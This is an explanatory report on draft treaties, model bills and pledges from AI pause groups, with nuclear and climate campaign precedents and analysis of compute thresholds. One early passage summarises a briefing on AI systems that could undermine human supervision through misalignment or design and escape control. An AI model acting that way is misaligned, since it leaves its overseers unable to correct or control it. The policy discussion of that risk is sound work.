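# Draft treaties, model bills and parliamentary pledges prepared by AI pause and safety groups

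## What the drafts are and how they could become law

Since 2023, several campaign groups that want governments to halt or restrain the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have been drafting laws. They have written treaties that no state has yet proposed, bills for sympathetic legislators to introduce, and short statements for members of parliament to sign. A series of AI incidents in the summer of 2026 brought the subject to legislators' attention. In September, more than 70 British MPs and peers (members of the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords) asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence. The government declined, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The same month, two members of the US Congress were introducing a bill to ban it in the United States, according to ABC News'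 *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

A draft treaty is written in treaty form by people who have no power to sign it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at a Californian research institute wrote one called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A foreign ministry can use such a text to see what negotiators would have to settle, or it can ignore the text entirely.

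A model bill is a full legislative text that somebody outside the legislature writes for a member to introduce. This is ordinary practice. The Hansard Society, a British parliamentary research charity, describes lobby groups encouraging MPs to adopt their proposals at the start of each session. A model bill saves the member weeks of drafting, but it has no standing until the member introduces it, and the member may rewrite it first.

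A pledge is a short statement that a legislator signs in public. It has no legal force and does not commit the signatory to any particular vote. Pledges are useful because a long list of signatories shows other legislators that the view is respectable.

### Superintelligence and the case for a halt

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work and might escape human control. Each draft has its own legal definition of ASI. Such a definition is hard to write because a court or an inspector would have to apply it to a kind of machine that does not yet exist.

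In a briefing for a debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library described two ways people could lose control of AI. They might stop supervising it properly, because its decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, or because competitors who supervise less get ahead. Or the AI might actively undermine supervision, either because somebody designed it to or through misalignment, where a system's behaviour conflicts with what its makers intended. The Library reported that experts agreed the AI systems of the time could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, later ones would.

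The groups that want a halt hold a much stronger view. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that researchers are not on course to solve the alignment problem (making an AI's goals match human intentions) before companies build something smarter than people, and that human extinction is then the default outcome. If that is right, regulation after the fact is useless because nobody would be able to apply it. MIRI (2026) expects catastrophe if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI with present methods, so a ban in one country would only move the danger elsewhere. Many experts doubt the premise about alignment, and readers who share that doubt will find much of what follows disproportionate.

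Most of the drafts must specify what a company may not do, and several rely on compute, the computing capacity used to train or run AI. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a vast quantity of data, and the size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law bans a run or requires somebody to monitor it. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them would need a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and longer in practice because chips seldom work at full speed. Drafters measure stocks of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing power.

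Drafters like to regulate compute because large training runs need large buildings full of expensive chips, which inspectors can find and count. But researchers keep discovering how to get the same ability from fewer operations, so any fixed threshold goes out of date.

### Who writes them

ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns and lobbies in Britain and the United States for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its *About Us* page mentions draft bills for both countries. MIRI, in Berkeley, began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky soon decided that alignment was an unsolved problem, and the institute spent most of two decades working on it. MIRI now says that its efforts failed and that all AI development should stop until somebody solves alignment.

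Joep Meindertsma founded the protest movement PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. PauseAI (2026) describes a federation of local groups and national chapters that wants a pause on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards are in place, and says it does not want a permanent stop. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leadership. The Existential Risk Observatory, established in 2021 and based in Amsterdam, works mainly on informing public debate. Its *New AI safety treaty paper out!* proposes a treaty under which a pause would begin when AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, judge the risks unacceptable.

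These are four different demands, and a legislator who agrees with one of them has not agreed with the rest.

### From a draft to a law

For a draft treaty to become law, a state must first take it up and persuade others to negotiate. Their diplomats then bargain over the wording and adopt a final text, which may be very different from the original, and governments sign it. For most major treaties, signing only signals an intention to join, and a state becomes bound when it ratifies under its own constitutional procedure. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve. In Britain, the government must lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and it binds only those states. Companies generally have no obligations under it until their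 own country passes a law to implement it.

In Britain, ministers introduce almost all the bills that become law. Other members can introduce private members' bills, and MPs have three ways to do so. Twenty MPs win the right in a ballot at the start of each session. Any MP can present a bill without making a speech. Under the Ten Minute Rule, a backbencher (an MP with no government post) can ask the House of Commons for permission to introduce one.

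The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) describes how the Ten Minute Rule works. An MP gives notice between five and 15 sitting days ahead, then speaks for up to ten minutes on a Tuesday or Wednesday, just after Question Time, when the chamber and the press are paying attention. One opponent may reply at similar length. If the House agrees, the MP carries a "dummy bill" to the clerks' table and names a day for second reading, the debate on the bill's principle. The bill's text does not have to exist at this point. UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)* says these bills are often a chance to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed."

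Private members' bills first run into difficulty at second reading. The Commons sets aside 13 Fridays a session for them, and ballot bills have priority on the first seven. Speeches have no time limit, so one or two opponents can keep talking until business ends at 2.30pm. Supporters can force a decision only if 100 MPs vote to close the debate, and most MPs are away in their constituencies on Fridays. Bills that the House has not reached by 2.30pm go forward only if nobody objects, and the objection often comes from the government. If a bill passes second reading and would require public spending, as one creating a regulator normally would, it then needs a money resolution, which only a minister can move. The bill still has to go through committee, report and third reading, and then the House of Lords. Ministers rarely have to vote down a bill they dislike, because they can let it run out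 of time.

The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* gives the House of Commons Library's figures on the results. Their totals for the sessions from 2010–12 to 2023–24 are as follows.

| Type of private member's bill | Introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot | 220 | 83 | 38% |
| Presentation | 971 | 17 | 1.8% |
| House of Lords | 523 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Ten Minute Rule | 806 | 5 | 0.6% |

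The ballot figure overstates an outsider's chances, because some of those bills are "handouts", which government departments draft and give to MPs who have won a place, so they already have ministers' support. The bills that pass also tend to be narrow. Four private members' bills from the Commons, two of them about dogs, had become law by 6 January 2026, about eighteen months into the session that opened in July 2024, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2026).

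There are exceptions. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* notes that Parliament legalised abortion and decriminalised homosexuality in 1967 through private members' bills. In 2019 MPs twice took control of the timetable from the government and passed acts to prevent a no-deal Brexit. A bill that fails can still lead to a change in the law. After one MP blocked a private member's bill against "upskirting" in 2018, ministers introduced their own. In each case, though, either the government came to support the change or a majority of the Commons was prepared to override it.

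An amendment does not have to wait for time of its own, because a member proposes it as a new clause in a bill that is already going through parliament, usually a government bill with time reserved for it. The clause has to fit the subject of that bill, so this route suits a single new power better than a whole system of regulation. A government with a majority can defeat the amendment. In 2026, ControlAI advised on an amendment that would let ministers order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency.

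A bill in the US Congress goes first to a committee, whose chair can decline to take it up, and most bills go no further. If the committee approves it, the House and the Senate must each pass the same text. The Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate first. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the two-year Congress ends, as the current one does in January 2027.

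### Why write a law that nobody has asked for

The usual defence of drafting in advance, despite such long odds, comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on several years of interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three largely separate streams. In the first, officials notice problems, often because of a disaster or a startling statistic. In the second, specialists float proposals, revise them and drop most of them, with no particular crisis in view. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and changes of personnel. Occasionally the three come together and a "policy window" opens. It tends to close quickly, because attention moves on, officials feel they have done something, or nobody has a workable proposal ready.

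In Kingdon's account, advocates who succeed have usually had their solution for years before finding a problem to attach it to. They spend those years getting policymakers used to the idea, which Kingdon called softening up. Private briefings and pledges fit that description well, while draft treaties and model bills are examples of the specialists' proposals.

The economist Milton Friedman gave much the same advice to free-market reformers. In a crisis, he wrote in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around" (reprinted in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises*, 2023). Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly argues that rapid progress towards global AI rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

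Friedman's theory supports drafting less than the drafters might like, because it is about ideas, and an idea can be available without being written as a legal text. The British government also employs its own drafters, who would probably start from scratch. A finished text is still useful because it shows that the idea can be written as law, which is reasonable to doubt for a ban on superintelligence.

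Rival proposals could benefit from the same window. The House of Lords Library briefing covered ControlAI's ban alongside a plan from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, for compulsory testing of general-purpose AI before release and powers for regulators to intervene. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but the party had published no bill by January 2026. An alarmed government could adopt either of these instead of the ban. Naomi Klein's *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) treated Friedman's remark as the creed of people who use public fear to push through policies that voters would reject in calmer times, and opponents of a halt could make the same democratic objection.

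### Readiness, specificity and reach

How useful a draft is when a political opportunity arises depends on several factors that are easily confused. One is readiness, meaning how close the text, as it stands, is to being fit to introduce, sign or enforce. This is fairly easy to judge by checking whether the text is complete or only an outline, whether it fits the procedure it would have to go through, and whether the agencies and inspection methods it relies on exist yet. A complete treaty can still be unready if it depends on a way of checking chips that engineers have not built.

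Specificity is how much a draft settles in its own text. A specific draft defines superintelligence in words a court could apply, sets a numerical threshold, names the body in charge and fixes the penalties, while a vague one leaves these to later regulations or a future conference of the parties. Some vagueness is sensible in a field that changes every few months, but it means supporters may not know what they are supporting.

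Reach covers who has signed or sponsored a text, how far it has advanced through formal procedure, and what the government says about it. Raw counts of supporters can mislead because signing a pledge takes a minute and carries little risk for a legislator, while sponsoring a bill takes time and puts some of their reputation at stake, and voting against their own party can end their career. Seventy signatures are therefore very different from seventy votes. Closing a Friday debate on a private member's bill in the Commons takes 100 votes, so seventy would not be enough.

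## Campaign drafts on nuclear weapons and climate change, 1997 to 2017

One earlier campaign drafted a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, and another drafted a two-page climate bill. Governments later adopted laws that kept the idea behind each draft but left out much of its text.

### A model treaty to abolish nuclear weapons

Campaigners drafted the nuclear treaty in response to a call from the UN General Assembly. In July 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament and bring the talks to a conclusion. That December the General Assembly voted 115 to 22, with 32 abstentions, to call for negotiations on a convention banning nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The nuclear powers did not start any. In April 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists, physicians, former diplomats and activists wrote a text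 that such negotiations could use, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. *Security and Survival* (1999), which International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War published with an association of lawyers and a network of engineers and scientists, contains a revised version and a commentary.

The group could not itself submit its Model Nuclear Weapons Convention to the UN, so Costa Rica submitted it in 1997 as a discussion draft. Ten years later, Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted an updated version, which appears in the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008). The same two states also offered it to a working group in Geneva, in a paper published as the United Nations' *Model Nuclear Weapons Convention* (2013).

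The 2007 version runs to nearly 80 pages and contains 80 numbered definitions. It sets out five phases. Within a year of the convention's entry into force, states would declare their weapons and take them off alert. Within two years they would separate warheads from missiles. After five years Russia and the United States could keep 1,000 warheads each, and China, France and Britain 100 each. After ten years these limits would fall to 50 and 10 respectively, and after 15 years to zero. A new agency could send inspectors to a suspected site at 12 hours' notice unless three quarters of its executive council voted to stop them. Individuals would have to report violations even where national security law forbade it, and could claim asylum if they did.

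Despite this detail, the text was unfinished. Square brackets mark wording that the drafters had not agreed or for which they offered alternatives, and nearly all the deadlines and warhead limits are in brackets. More seriously, the drafters did not include the "Verification Annex", which the articles repeatedly cite for the technical rules of inspection. Those rules are the hard part, because an inspector has to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one.

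The model would enter into force only after every nuclear-armed state had ratified it, so any nuclear-armed state that opposed it could block it. However, any state could waive that condition for itself and be bound early.

### The treaty that states adopted in 2017

The UN finally held negotiations in 2017, with Costa Rican ambassador Elayne Whyte Gómez presiding. The Permanent Mission of Costa Rica (2017) circulated the first draft by letter on 22 May, and the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July. UN News' *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons* gives the vote as 122 in favour, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*. No state with nuclear weapons participated.

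The table compares the 2007 model with the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

| | Model convention, 2007 | Treaty, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans development, testing, production, stockpiling, transfer, use and threat of use | Bans the same acts, and expressly bans hosting another state's weapons |
| Missiles and weapons-grade material | States destroy or convert delivery vehicles and stop producing the material | No equivalent ban |
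| Timetable | Five phases over 15 years, with warhead limits | A deadline for the parties to set later |
| Verification | New agency, monitoring system and short-notice inspections, but no technical annex | Existing safeguards on nuclear material, plus an authority for the parties to designate later |
| Individuals | Crimes under the treaty itself, with protection for informants | Each state punishes violations under its own law |
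| Victims of use and testing | No article | Medical care, rehabilitation and clean-up of contaminated land |
| Entry into force | All nuclear-armed states and at least 65 states in total | Any 50 states |

The adopted treaty therefore kept the comprehensive ban and dropped most of the provisions for carrying it out. A nuclear-armed state that joins must take its weapons off operational status at once and, within 60 days, submit a plan for destroying them. It must then negotiate that plan with a "competent international authority", which the treaty does not name. ICAN, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, says the state has up to ten years to destroy its weapons. At their first meeting in 2022, five years after the treaty was adopted, the parties set up a working group led by New Zealand and Mexico to consider who the authority should be, and a scientific group to advise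 on verification, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons*.

Leaving out the inspection rules was probably sensible. The nuclear-armed states had stayed away, so the negotiators had nobody to bargain with over inspectors' access to warheads. But the treaty would need much more work before anyone could use it to oversee a nuclear power's disarmament.

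The change to the entry-into-force rule mattered at least as much, because the treaty would still not be in force under the model's rule. It came into force under its own rule in 2021, and by December 2026, 101 countries had joined or were in the process of joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states remained outside, along with the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection.

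The treaty has many members but has not removed any warheads. Its supporters answer that it strengthens the norm against nuclear weapons and may discourage other countries from acquiring them. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), the first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with agreement on an international mechanism to help victims, including people harmed by earlier nuclear tests, but governments put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

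It is uncertain how much the 1997 model influenced the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Treaty banning nuclear weapons adopted* (2017) credits governments, UN agencies, the Red Cross and ICAN with the success of the negotiations. The two texts contain similar prohibitions, but this is weak evidence of influence, because the model's drafters had borrowed from the conventions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. The clearest link is Costa Rica, which sponsored the model from the start and later presided over the conference. The model at least kept a detailed proposal for abolition in circulation at the UN for years when no negotiations were under way. Its sponsors wrote in their 2007 letter that they did not expect a real convention to replicate it exactly.

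### A two-page climate bill

The British climate campaign moved much faster. *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Neil Carter and Mike Childs, gives the fullest account of it. Carter, a political scientist, interviewed ministers' advisers and officials. Childs helped run the campaign for Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, so part of the account is an insider's.

In 2004 the British government seemed likely to miss its target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2010. Bryony Worthington, a campaigner at Friends of the Earth, thought the target was also badly designed. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so total emissions over many years matter most, but a country can meet a target for a single year after emitting heavily in all the years before it. Worthington wanted a series of five-year budgets running to 2050, each limiting total emissions for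 its period.

Early in 2005 a colleague, Martyn Williams, turned the idea into a two-page draft bill. Emissions would have to fall by at least 3% every year. Ministers would report to Parliament annually and lose pay if they failed repeatedly. Friends of the Earth's *The Big Ask* equates the annual cuts with an 80% cut by 2050, although cutting 3% a year for 45 years comes to about 75%. The draft deliberately did not prescribe how to make the cuts, because a position on nuclear power, for instance, would have started a row and driven some supporters away.

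Williams wrote the text as a private member's bill, but the campaigners knew that only the government could get a measure on this scale through Parliament. Three MPs, one from each of the main parties, presented the bill on 7 April 2005. A general election was a month away, so there was no time for it to pass.

After the election, Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign built around an Early Day Motion. MPs sign these formal motions to show support for a cause, and the Commons hardly ever debates them. Motion 178 referred to the bill and its annual 3% cuts, and expressed the hope that "such a Bill will be brought forward in this Parliament". In all, 415 MPs signed it and three later withdrew their signatures (UK Parliament, 2005). The remaining 412 made up 64% of the Commons and included a majority of each party's MPs. The campaign won their support mostly through constituents,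 and found that about 200 postcards were usually enough to persuade an MP to sign.

### Why the government gave way, and what survived

Ministers resisted for more than a year. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, rejected the idea of a new law in 2005. By May 2006 about 300 MPs had signed, but Beckett's successor, David Miliband, was still unconvinced.

Party competition then gave the government a reason to support a bill. David Cameron, Conservative leader since December 2005, was using the environment to soften his party's image. On 1 September 2006 he appeared beside the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a climate bill, and the Liberal Democrats backed one the same day. Miliband reportedly said in private, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea." Within six weeks he told Parliament that the government would legislate.

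The signatures mattered because they showed each party leader that their own MPs wanted a bill. Carter and Childs also point to stronger climate science, growing press coverage and pressure from business. Energy companies had asked the prime minister for annual targets in 2005 because they wanted certainty before investing. The Stern report, a government review of the economics of climate change, appeared on 30 October 2006, after Miliband's announcement, so it could have strengthened the case for the bill but could not have prompted the decision.

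The government's draft of March 2007 kept the main principle of the campaign's bill, a legal duty to cut emissions that Parliament could monitor. It dropped the annual targets, which Miliband had called "silly" because one cold winter could push up fuel use and put ministers in breach. The Climate Change Act 2008 set five-year budgets, with a yearly range as a guide, and had no penalty on ministers' pay. Because the government refused binding annual targets, Carter and Childs's more modest verdict is better than the claim in Friends of the Earth's own history that the final bill included all three of its major demands.

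The five-year budgets were close to Worthington's first proposal, so the Act resembled the original idea more than the campaign's published text. Miliband had by then recruited Worthington to help draft the government's bill. The campaign's two-page draft lacked another important feature of the Act, an independent committee on climate change. Cameron had included one in a rival model bill in October 2006.

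Campaigners won changes while the bill was before Parliament. The government had proposed a 60% cut in emissions by 2050. More than 80 Labour MPs called for 80%, the new committee recommended the same figure, and ministers accepted it in October 2008. They also promised to include aviation and shipping, although the Act excluded international flights and voyages until ministers made regulations to add them. The Commons approved the bill on 28 October 2008 by 463 votes to three, according to Carter and Childs.

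### How typical these successes are

Neither law resulted from a sudden disaster, so having a text ready can help even when pressure builds slowly. The nuclear treaty came 20 years after the model, with no nuclear attack or major accident with a weapon in between. A contest between party leaders opened the policy window for the climate bill. The text need not be old, since the government adopted the idea of a climate law about 18 months after Friends of the Earth had drafted one.

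Both examples were chosen with hindsight. Campaigns whose drafts failed leave fewer histories, and most private members' bills fail. In 2019 USA Today and the Arizona Republic counted bills in American state legislatures that copied model texts, and found that copying was common. This is good evidence that legislators will use other people's wording, but much weaker evidence about a campaign's chances, because the count leaves out every draft that no legislator picked up. It also does not establish that a law would have failed without the model text.

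Friends of the Earth had less success when it took the Big Ask to the rest of Europe in 2008, just before the financial crisis pushed climate change down the agenda. In Hungary, more than 400 civil society groups and the parliament's environment committee supported a draft climate bill. The government withdrew it under pressure from the fossil fuel industry shortly before the April 2010 election, and the next government did not revive it. Several other European countries later passed climate laws, but Carter and Childs do not claim that the campaign caused them.

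Britain's House of Commons debated the Climate and Nature Bill at second reading on 24 January 2025 and adjourned the debate without a decision. A later motion supporting the bill, recorded in UK Parliament's *Climate and Nature Bill* (2025), received 106 signatures, about a quarter as many as the Big Ask.

Friends of the Earth had also campaigned before 2005 for laws on home energy, road traffic and cold homes. All three campaigns led to Acts of Parliament through private members' bills, but Carter and Childs judge them much less successful than the Big Ask. The group applied lessons from them to the climate bill. It asked for a target every year instead of the single target 15 years away it had accepted before, and it sought a government bill from the start.

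## The first AI treaty drafts and a US model bill, 2023 and 2024

The demand to halt advanced AI first reached a wide public in March 2023, through an open letter with no legal text attached. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI open letter* asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. The letter also gave no way to decide whether a partly trained system was more powerful than GPT-4.

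More than 30,000 people signed the six-month pause letter, according to Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), but AI companies carried on. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop them, because their executives were in a "race to the bottom". If each company keeps going for fear of its rivals, an appeal is unlikely to stop them, but a law that binds them all might. By the end of 2023 campaigners had written two draft treaties.

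### Why the drafters chose to limit compute

Both treaties limit the compute that a developer may use to train a model. Andrea Miotti (2023), the director of ControlAI, set out the reasoning in *Taking control*, shortly before Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit in November 2023. He argued that the risk of extinction comes chiefly from "scaling", the building of ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. Only a few companies do this, and they need expensive hardware that is located in a few places. Most useful AI work, such as cancer detection, does not depend on scaling, so governments could restrict scaling and leave other AI work alone.

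Miotti also rejected the main alternative of letting companies continue until tests showed that a model was dangerous. That policy needs a complete list of dangerous abilities and a reliable test for each, and nobody has either. Users also keep discovering new abilities in models long after release. A compute limit avoids this problem because officials can calculate the size of a training run from the number of chips and how long they will run, before anybody knows what the finished model can do.

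The United Nations' brief on checking compliance, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), supports much of this case. The most advanced AI needs enormous computing power, and the amount used in training had doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Governments can also withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm.

Sastry and colleagues (2024) warned in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that badly designed controls on compute could harm privacy and the economy and concentrate power. Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and noted that the link between compute and ability is an observed pattern that may not last. Researchers also disagree about which compute to count. A cap that covers only the main training run would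 still let developers improve a model afterwards by refining it further or letting it compute for longer before it answers.

### A treaty for a global compute cap

In November 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil published their Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The current version of the paper lists only Miotti as an author.

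The treaty sets two compute limits. States would ban the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. Developers of systems between a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold would have to show that they were following safeguards such as security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute.

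A thousand H100 chips at full speed would reach the upper limit in about twelve days, and a single H100 would reach the lower limit in the same time. The safeguards would therefore apply to many university laboratories and small firms, so Miotti's assurance that most AI work could continue unhindered is more accurate for the ban than for the lower tier.

Miotti described 10²⁴ FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT". Outside researchers have estimated that OpenAI used about twenty times that much compute to train GPT-4, which was already on sale when the treaty appeared. Because the ban covers possession and use and has no exception for existing systems, governments that joined would have had to take GPT-4 off the market. That would have made it very hard to win support for the treaty in 2023, and companies have released more products that it would outlaw every year since.

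The treaty also contains a drafting error, or at least a serious loophole. It defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers do most of the arithmetic in large training runs with shorter numbers, usually 16-bit or 8-bit, because it is faster. Read literally, the treaty would not count most of a modern training run towards either limit.

The drafters expected the cap to change. They wrote into the treaty that dangerous systems would need less compute over time, and they called both thresholds "imperfect proxies". The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit, and the text implies that they would normally lower it. However, the treaty contains no formula for lowering it and no voting rule. Annual reviews may also be too infrequent, since Scholefield and colleagues cite two specialists in compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who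 favour revisions as often as every couple of months.

An international agency would eventually take over adjusting both limits. It could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The treaty does not create this agency, but states promise to negotiate one in good faith. They make a similar promise about letting independent evaluators investigate inside their borders. Until then, they would report their own large stocks of advanced chips. They would also protect whistleblowers, set up a hotline between leaders and hold regular drills to prove they could stop a training run before or immediately after it crossed the limit.

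The compute cap treaty sets no penalty for a state that violates it. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any of them could leave on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events. These terms are a weak basis for enforcement. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. The compute cap treaty has no trade provisions.

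The draft treaty would come into force 60 days after the second ratification. This avoids a problem in the model nuclear convention, which a single unwilling nuclear power could keep from taking effect. But two countries with no AI industry could bring the AI treaty into force without slowing AI development.

In *Taking control*, Miotti had proposed one exception to the cap. A Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only body allowed to work on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Its staff would study how to control such systems in secure facilities, without pressure from competitors. The treaty gives the future agency a similar research role but no exemption from the ban, so it is unclear how large a system the agency could train.

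One reader, commenting on a forum copy of *International treaty for global compute caps*, thought exempting an international consortium from the cap would be a very bad idea. The case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build such a system safely, and this is as true of an international laboratory as of OpenAI. Having no rivals would remove the pressure to hurry, but the consortium's researchers still wouldn't know how to build the system safely, and at some point they might have to train the dangerous system in order to study it.

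No state has proposed the treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the later draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI keeps the treaty's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP and adds a separate limit on refining an existing model.

### The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation

Volunteers wrote the second draft of 2023. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, had estimated the effects of two policies, the six-month pause and an international treaty. Their treaty outline proposed banning large training runs and dismantling large clusters of chips. Tolga Bilge, a master's student in mathematics and one of the forecasters, asked for money on a crowdfunding site to develop the outline further. The budget in Manifund's *Forecasting Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* totals $9,000, of which $2,000 was for work on the treaty itself.

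In the application, Bilge explained that he wanted to draft a treaty no government had requested so that a good model would exist by the time the international community began work. He also warned that the project might attract little attention, that a push for an early treaty might produce a weak one that made a strong one harder to get later, and that badly motivated people might capture the new institutions.

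The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) is stricter on companies than Miotti and Wasil's proposal, but looser on an international laboratory. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban everyone, including the laboratory, from developing models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory would also study safety and alignment, and an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission would oversee the treaty.

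The absolute ceiling partly answers the objection to an exempt laboratory, because it would have let the laboratory build systems of roughly GPT-4's size but no larger. But the ceiling would need to fall as algorithms improved, or the laboratory could build steadily more capable systems without exceeding it.

Bilge also led an open letter, published on 30 October 2023, two days before the British summit. *Urging an International AI Treaty* proposes limits on training compute that governments would lower over time, a shared safety laboratory and a commission to monitor compliance. Countries would also get access to AI models that stayed within safe limits, which would give them less reason to race to build their own. The early proposals contain few other incentives for countries to join.

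PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) lists well-placed signatories such as Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who had briefed the UN Security Council; and Luke Muehlhauser, a member of Anthropic's board. They signed a letter in favour of a treaty, and the press release describes TAISC separately as "a first attempt" at a blueprint. Their signatures are evidence that they supported the idea of a treaty, but not that any of them accepted Bilge's thresholds.

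The letter asked the summit to set up a working group on a treaty. The summit ended instead with a plan for governments and companies to test the most advanced models. Bilge later joined ControlAI as a policy researcher and is named on the group's next major text.

Legislators were also starting to use compute thresholds, but mostly to decide which developers had extra duties. The table compares the two treaties with the main laws and bills of the period, using figures from Scholefield and colleagues' review.

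| Text | Special rules start at (FLOP) | Absolute ban starts at (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty, 2023 | 10²¹, safeguards | 10²⁴ |
| TAISC, 2023 | 10²³, joint laboratory only | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵, extra duties | None |
| President Biden's executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶, reporting | None |
| California's Senate Bill 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶, safety duties | None |

PauseAI's treaty proposal set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the EU's. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, but the governor vetoed it, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The bill failed in the state where most of the leading American AI companies are based, even though its threshold was a thousand times higher than TAISC's and it included no ban.

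### A model bill for the US Congress

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, released the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a complete bill for any member of Congress to introduce. According to the group's *Model Legislation* (2024), the bill has five main parts: permits for advanced AI, monitoring of hardware, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The group had posted a page about the bill in March, linking the text to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories.

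A cap forces a developer that reaches the limit to stop, however careful it has been, while under a permit system officials can let it continue if it satisfies them that the work is safe. Permits are more flexible and probably easier to defend in Congress, but they depend on officials being able to recognise a safe system, which Miotti thought nobody could do.

The emergency powers drew criticism in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the magazine's contributor had overstated their length as six months, and that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Because critics had a full text, they could argue about a particular clause, which was impossible with the pause letter.

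The bill had no sponsors in Congress when it was released, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), and it got no further. By July the Center for AI Policy had turned to smaller requests. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) cited a short congressional calendar and an election year, and asked for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection.

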